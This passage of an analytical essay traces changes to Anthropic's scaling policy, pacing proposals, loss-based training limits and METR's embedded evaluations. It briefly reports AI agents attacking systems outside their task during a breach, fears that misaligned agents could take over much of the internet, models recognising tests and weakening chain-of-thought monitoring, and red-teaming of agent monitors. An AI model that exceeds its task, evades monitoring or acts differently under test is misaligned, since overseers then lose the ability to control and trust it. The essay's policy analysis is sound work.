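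Anthropic has also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now uses ASL only as a name for safeguards on existing models. For future dangers, it says a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, so it thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Aguirre asked for something very similar in 2023. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision about its own models.

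### The promise to pause, before and after

Two commitments in version 3.0 can still require a delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Version | Wording | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | Whenever Anthropic's scaling outstrips its safety procedures |
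| 2.0 (2024) | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Whenever safeguards are inadequate, with an exception for less careful rivals |
| 3.0 (2026), industry recommendations | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | At every threshold |
| 3.0, Anthropic in the lead | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one |
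| 3.0, careful competitors | Delay until Anthropic at least matches their protection | Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can contain catastrophic risk |

In 2023, Anthropic's default was to pause, with an exception for emergencies. Now it continues by default and has to delay only if its competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with poor security is three months behind. Anthropic would not have to delay, because it has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. A theft or an accident at the rival is also most likely in this case.

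In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Avery Lotz of Axios quoted Amodei's view that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait, and that obligation would end as soon as it lost the lead.

Anthropic also committed to making a serious effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could do so at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

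In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The company had always had that freedom, so the clarification did not replace the obligation it had given up. By May, the policy had reached version 3.3.

### Reports and a roadmap

Much of version 3.0 concerns what Anthropic will publish. Every three to six months, it will issue a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. The report has to cover the models' abilities, the threats Anthropic considered, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic also has to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. This requirement partly does what Campos wanted, but it sets no numerical limit.

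If Anthropic continues largely because its rivals would create the danger anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs, say how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

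This is more open than the 2023 flexibility clause, which did not require a public admission. Anthropic will publish its reasoning, with redactions for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. The reviewers would see almost everything and publish their opinion, normally within 30 days. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organization must not depend entirely on work from AI companies. They could embarrass the company but not stop it from training or releasing a model.

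Anthropic's plans for improving its safeguards are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is a method of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff or by other AI systems. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress, but it says these goals are "not hard commitments". It also says it will try not to lower goals merely because it failed to reach them. That statement is useful because in 2024 Anthropic missed a testing deadline and then lengthened the interval between tests.

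### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In its announcement, Anthropic described the old policy as a partial success. It said the ASL-3 requirements had led its staff to build better systems for blocking dangerous requests, at a reasonable cost. It also said that other developers had adopted similar policies and that governments had drawn on them. But Anthropic gave three reasons why it could not continue unchanged.

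One was the ambiguity of the tests. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high, since knowing about pathogens is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end.

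This is a serious problem for ARC Evals' original idea, which relied on optimists and pessimists trusting the same tests. Unclear results made it harder to persuade other people to act, but they are a weaker reason for giving up the pause, because they also made it harder to call the models safe. Anthropic had responded to unclear results in 2025 by adding safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept a rule to wait when results were unclear.

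Anthropic's next reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety despite rapid progress in AI, and had shifted their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. Safety had made little headway in the US federal government. Anthropic still thought effective regulation was achievable, but it now expected it to take a long time, and no longer believed that governments would act simply because models crossed certain thresholds.

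The remaining reason was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights. RAND's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. RAND called meeting it "currently not possible" and thought doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

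It deserves credit for that. However, in 2023 ARC Evals had considered dangers with no adequate safeguard, and had suggested that a developer might then commit to pausing indefinitely. Anthropic concluded that it had to drop the commitment. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

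Whether that would happen depends on how far behind the rivals are and how much its research protects anyone. Anthropic estimated neither in the policy. It also acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen" and said it was preparing for one that looked likely.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

The old policy also had a weakness that GovAI's researchers had pointed out, which is that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would set it back. Suppose tests suggest an even chance that a new model has crossed a threshold that would require the company to stop training for six months. If the staff interpret the results cautiously, the company is certain to lose six months, but if they interpret them leniently, it loses nothing unless something later goes wrong, and much of that harm would fall on other people.

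This can affect the outcome even if nobody lies. Staff can commission another study, decide that a borderline score is inconclusive, or look harder for flaws in the tests that a model passed than in those it failed. The temptation grows as the safeguards become more burdensome. It was weak in May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place.

Without the automatic halt, Anthropic can now publish a finding that one of its models is dangerous and keep training. It therefore has less reason to avoid such findings, and the public may get better information as a result. But Anthropic has also lost some of its incentive to prevent such dangers, and that incentive was one of the main benefits it had claimed for the 2023 policy.

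Anthropic also still has some of its old incentive to decide that a model is not highly capable, because it makes that decision itself. If it decides that a model is highly capable, it may have to submit to an outside review, and to delay development if it is clearly ahead. Giving the decision to somebody with no stake in the next training run would address this problem more directly, whether or not the consequence was a pause.

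### Karnofsky in 2023 and 2026

Karnofsky, who had promoted RSPs from outside the industry in 2023, was the lead author of version 3. He defended it in his own post but conceded that early supporters of RSPs had expected too much of capability tests.

His reasoning is closer to his earlier views than the change in policy might suggest. In 2023 he feared that a partial pause could leave AI development to the people least worried about its risks, and version 3.0 applies the same argument to a pause by a single company. He also expected that the first conditions for a pause would need revising.

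But he had recommended RSPs largely because people who disagreed about the danger could accept a rule that stopped development under specified conditions. Anthropic's policy now contains such a rule only for cases where its competitors are far behind or just as careful. He had also thought that such a standard would be most of what anyone could get if there was little political support for tough regulation. In 2026, the lack of political support was one of Anthropic's reasons for removing the conditional pause.

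Anthropic could reconcile the two positions by arguing that the industry standard Karnofsky had imagined never existed. Such a standard would bind competitors too, and by 2026 several of them had no real commitment to stop training. This defense is reasonable, but in 2023 he had presented the policies as something worried companies could adopt before everyone else did.

### What the change says about the 2023 dispute

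The critics had correctly predicted how a company would behave. Campos had expected each developer to argue that it had to stay at the frontier for the sake of safety, and Anthropic's new policy contains almost exactly that argument. Aguirre had said that the competition driving companies to scale would also discourage them from pausing. Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it required any great sacrifice. It got its board's approval and explained the change publicly, as its rules for policy changes required.

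The endorsers can fairly answer that they never thought voluntary promises would be enough. Christiano and Karnofsky both said so in 2023, even though saying it hardly helped the policies they were promoting. A company acting alone could not solve a problem that depended on all of its competitors, and governments had not required them to take part.

That answer defends the endorsers against the charge that they promised too much for voluntary policies, but it gives less support to their prediction that the policies would bring regulation closer. The policies most influenced the rules that demand the least of developers, since the laws that followed mostly require companies to publish frameworks and assess their risks. Anthropic said it had also hoped that governments and other companies would act together once models reached important thresholds, and that this had happened only partly.

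It is harder to say that campaigning for an immediate halt would have worked better, because the political climate Anthropic described would have been at least as hostile to an unconditional pause. By September, though, the head of a leading company had come to support the pause advocates' argument that AI was moving too fast.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The breach at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over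 much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

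Amodei distinguished pacing from a pause. Under pacing, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He still thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak models of that time. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn so much more from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

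In 2023, the anonymous researcher made this same argument for a later pause, and the evidence from newer models supports it. But the open letter also called for time for governments to create regulators and for outsiders to write shared safety rules. Those tasks did not need a more capable model, and in February 2026 Anthropic cited slow progress on them as a reason for changing its policy.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, according to Dave Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but he did not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of the company winning the race. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. He also objected to Amodei's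 comparison of Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because the evaluators lack the serious government penalties that bank supervisors can rely on.

Amodei partly answered this in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole. He wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, as Lotz reported. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

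Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found that last belief frustrating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserted, rather than argued, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought America should resume as slowly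 as it could without losing.

### A wait before AI improves AI

The speed limit is the most concrete of Amodei's proposals. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would start by experimenting with a 14-day wait for each model that advanced the frontier. Its promise applies only to research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, so staff could still use the new model for other work, including safety research.

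This trigger doesn't require testing whether a model is dangerous. The period starts when training ends, and its length doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a laboratory study. That avoids the ambiguity Anthropic complained about in February. Checking compliance would still require access to the company's internal records, because outsiders can't see which model its researchers use. Someone would also have to judge whether a model advanced the frontier and whether particular work counted as capabilities research. Evaluators inside the company could do this, and Amodei called them the key to verifying any pacing commitment.

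But the wait ends after a fixed time, whether or not the safeguards are ready. The kind of pause ARC Evals proposed would last until the missing safeguards were in place, which might take a day or ten years.

The waiting period might also achieve little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could accelerate its own development. They estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. These estimates depend on a speculative model, but even the longer delay falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said would bring the benefit.

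The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about Amodei's proposals. In September, he had compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, much as Tegmark had compared it to a hidden cliff in 2023. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the decisive level of capability, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

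Anthropic had also come closer to a pause by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the run moved from November to January.

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its obligation to wait for safeguards, it chose to wait for them anyway. This counts against the claim that a company in a close race can't accept any unilateral delay. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although other news also affected the price. The delay was still at Anthropic's discretion. The company published neither a threshold that had required the delay nor a test it had to pass before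 resuming, so outsiders can't tell whether six weeks was enough.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave the companies another setting in which to discuss limits. Altman said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that laboratories had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems. Amodei added that the accord had advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators.

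The White House's involvement is a change from September 2023, when ARC Evals addressed its proposal to individual developers. But an agreement to establish standards postpones the most difficult decision, the level at which development should stop. Altman hoped that discussing OpenAI's newest proposal would help.

### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

That proposal came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on November 22. It relies on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of documents. To measure its loss, researchers give it text it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss is

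L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25 would have a loss of about 0.73. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The perplexity here is about 2.1, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

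Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from this one process, and that other techniques mainly harness it. If so, loss would give developers a common scale for general ability. He expected further transformative capabilities when models reached a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what those capabilities would be. Pachocki also proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

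Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He expected such monitoring and other current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models improved, and models to get better at recognizing when they were being tested.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also used loss, as one way to estimate effective compute and so decide when to run the next dangerous-capability tests. Pachocki would make loss part of the limit itself. A developer would have to stop even if nobody had found dangerous abilities, which would help because, as he wrote, "we may not be testing for them today". His proposal is therefore closer to the open letter's limit at GPT-4 than to ARC Evals' thresholds, although the letter's limit was meant to be measured in computation.

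Staff at METR welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz reports that a colleague who posts as Tenobrus was unsure perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than computation alone because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. The anonymous researcher had raised the same problem with fixed computation limits in 2023.

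The figures also suggested that companies might have little time to agree on a limit. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take a developer almost 11 months at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one. Companies that spent a year negotiating a limit in that range could all be well past it before they agreed.

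The acceleration may not be as sharp as it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admitted that its sample was small. Mowshowitz doubted Ord's explanation but thought it was possible.

### What a loss limit would miss

Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models over time. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, each with a total loss of 90. One divides the words into 120 tokens, for an average loss of 0.75 per token, and the other into 150, for an average of 0.60. A rule against going below 0.68 would stop only the second developer, although neither model is better. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and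 that the adjustment was not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, for instance, would give both models the same score.

A fair comparison would also need a shared test text that no company had trained on. The test would require the raw models, which only the developers have, so an auditor would have to get access to those models or trust the companies' figures.

A developer might cheat by making its model look less capable than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, though he thought loss was harder to manipulate than most other measures. There was a similar worry in 2023 that companies would suppress the particular ability a test measured, but here an auditor would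 have only one number to protect.

Even if developers reported their figures honestly, those figures would leave out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observed that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit a little below GPT-4's loss, it would hardly have restrained OpenAI before 2026.

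Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and co-founder, replied to Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw drawbacks in using it for a limit. Developers who could not lower their loss any further would have a reason to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica, summarizing the reply, notes that they could also spend the waiting time inventing better training methods and then move quickly once the limit rose. This is the overhang argument applied to ideas instead of chips. Kaplan wrote that a complete system of pacing would have to deal with these problems, but that he was eager to work on shared measures.

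Stein-Perlman's first choice was to cap the computing power available to developers, and his second was to require delays before they used new models. Either would restrict AI research more directly than a limit on the finished model's ability.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What has to stop | What ends it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | A dangerous ability appears before its safeguards are ready | Scaling, deployment or both | Adequate safeguards | The developer, with some means of outside verification |
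| Anthropic's version 3.0, when in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and no close rival | Development and deployment, as needed | A strong case that the risk is contained, or the loss of its lead | Mainly Anthropic, which publishes its reasoning |
| Amodei's waiting period | A company finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to improve future models | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 in the proposed law | Evaluators with access to internal records |
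| Pachocki's common limits | A model reaches an agreed loss, alongside other measurements | Development beyond the limit | A specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI | An auditor with the raw models and a shared test text |

Pachocki's proposal has the most demanding condition for resuming, and it leaves the same gap that Hubinger left in 2023, when he wanted policies to reserve a place for safety tests that nobody had yet invented. Stein-Perlman thought researchers had no way to get strong evidence that continuing was safe and were unlikely to find one soon. If so, a common limit would either last a very long time or be abandoned under pressure from the companies waiting to resume. Davidmanheim concluded that, given the uncertainty and the size of the risk, developers should begin by stopping all training until they had agreed on the rules.

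## How the proposal changed relations between evaluators and laboratories

When ARC Evals published its proposal in 2023, it was testing companies' models with their permission and advising Anthropic on its policy. This put it in an awkward position, because under the proposed rules the results of tests like its own would determine when a company had to stop scaling. Such rules might give evaluators leverage over the laboratories. They might also lead the two sides to agree too easily, or leave evaluators dependent on companies that could deny them access.

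### Access by permission

Companies did not have to show ARC Evals their models. The group later said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its tests as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, which did not amount to meaningful oversight.

ARC Evals' official neutrality on pausing AI was convenient, since a company would be less willing to open its systems to people campaigning to stop its work. The neutrality could still be sincere, because an evaluator also needs the trust of people on both sides of the question.

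ARC Evals, later renamed METR, stood to gain importance from rules that made dangerous-capability evaluations essential, but Beth Barnes said laboratories had never paid it to run them. Laboratories did give it free access to their models, in several cases for general research as well as for particular tests. At that time, METR accepted donations from laboratory employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

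METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore survive financially if it lost any company's goodwill, but it could not do its present work without the companies' data.

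That dependence affects what METR publishes. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before it came out, and METR removed some details, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of this changed the conclusions or the tone. He thought company review was reasonable for a publication that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a more ambitious pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with the companies had shaped the process. A company could drop out quietly, METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims. It also said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart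 from the cases it noted.

METR also has to keep some information from its own staff. METR (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity for confidential information. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a code name. The same policy covers METR's relationships with laboratories, its policy work and its funding. These precautions are reasonable in exchange for access, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge how close METR is to the companies.

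### From testing models to checking arguments

METR came to evaluate companies' reasoning as well as their models. In January 2025 it argued that models could be dangerous before release, so testing them just before release was an inadequate safeguard. By November, it had made risk assessment one of its three main lines of work, alongside research on capabilities and on monitoring (METR, 2025).

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and METR agreed. According to the review, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions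 of both the report and the review. These exchanges probably improved the report, but they also meant that METR was judging an argument it had helped to strengthen.

The next review, in March 2026, was also fairly favorable. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly. That month METR also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

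METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about its staff's use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it fully automated the work.

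METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. But it advised people to read the first review, which judged the report as METR had originally received it. This was a good decision, because if METR had published only the second review, readers would not have learned how weak the original report was.

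### A team inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the decision to the promise Amodei had made in September and to the White House accord, whose signatories had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some material would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would instead study the private material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

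METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

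*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

During the same weeks, METR was finishing a review under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had engaged them before the October announcement. Comparing this review with the embedded team's first product shows how the terms changed.

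| | Review of misalignment risk, October 20 | Assessment of research speed, November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Internal data, interviews and the private Risk Report |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

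The new terms gave METR more freedom to publish, but the public saw a smaller share of the relevant evidence because METR now had far more to reveal. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Neither right lets METR stay if Anthropic wants it to leave. Amodei had made the commitment unilaterally, and critics pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw it the same way.

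### The November assessments

METR published two texts on November 5, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. In one, it estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. In the other, it reviewed what Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report about the dangers of automating AI research.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The most visible evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

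The 95% confidence interval for this figure was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made different analysis choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

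METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. One Anthropic employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. Working much faster also doesn't necessarily speed up model improvement by the same amount, because a researcher who prepares ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

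Several figures near two were now in circulation, and they measured different things.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | How much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, in its public August report |
| Just below 2, but plausibly above it | The same, in the private version of the report |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one of the leading indicators in the private report |
| 1.9 | Growth in the benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
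| About 2 | METR's overall judgment of Anthropic's progress in October |

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to describe the speedup publicly. The public report called it significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR thought readers would have learned more if the report had described the speedup as roughly a factor of two.

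METR was right about the wording. At a factor of 1.97, a company makes two years' worth of progress in about 12.2 months, instead of 12 months at a factor of two, a difference of less than a week. Nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

The figure mattered because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy imposed additional duties once a model could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

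These two conclusions are compatible. An early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous, so the risk should usually still be low when a model crosses it. ARC Evals had asked for this kind of margin in 2023.

METR's own staff read the evidence differently. Thomas Kwa argued in July that AI was plausibly more than doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, and noted that some colleagues disagreed. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already seemed to have been crossed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra based this on colleagues' findings and on Anthropic's policy.

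Some of the disagreement may come from asking what caused the acceleration. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed. If the causes are additive, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI's share amounted to a doubling. A company could therefore be moving twice as fast without crossing a threshold for AI's contribution. The choice of baseline also matters, since version 3.0 used the pace from 2018 to 2024 and METR compared October with a later period.

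### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

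Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, gave two reasons for the redactions, which he admitted made METR's work harder to check. The first is that if Anthropic has found a faster way to improve its models, publishing the details could speed up the whole industry. That reason is hard to dismiss, because people worried about acceleration would want this least. The second is that the same details are worth a great deal to Anthropic commercially. An outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed.

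The missing evidence covers some of the most important questions. Mowshowitz noted that METR reported finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He praised the company for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions in exchange for it. He also supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would not depend on the company's permission, and members of Congress could read the evidence without publishing it.

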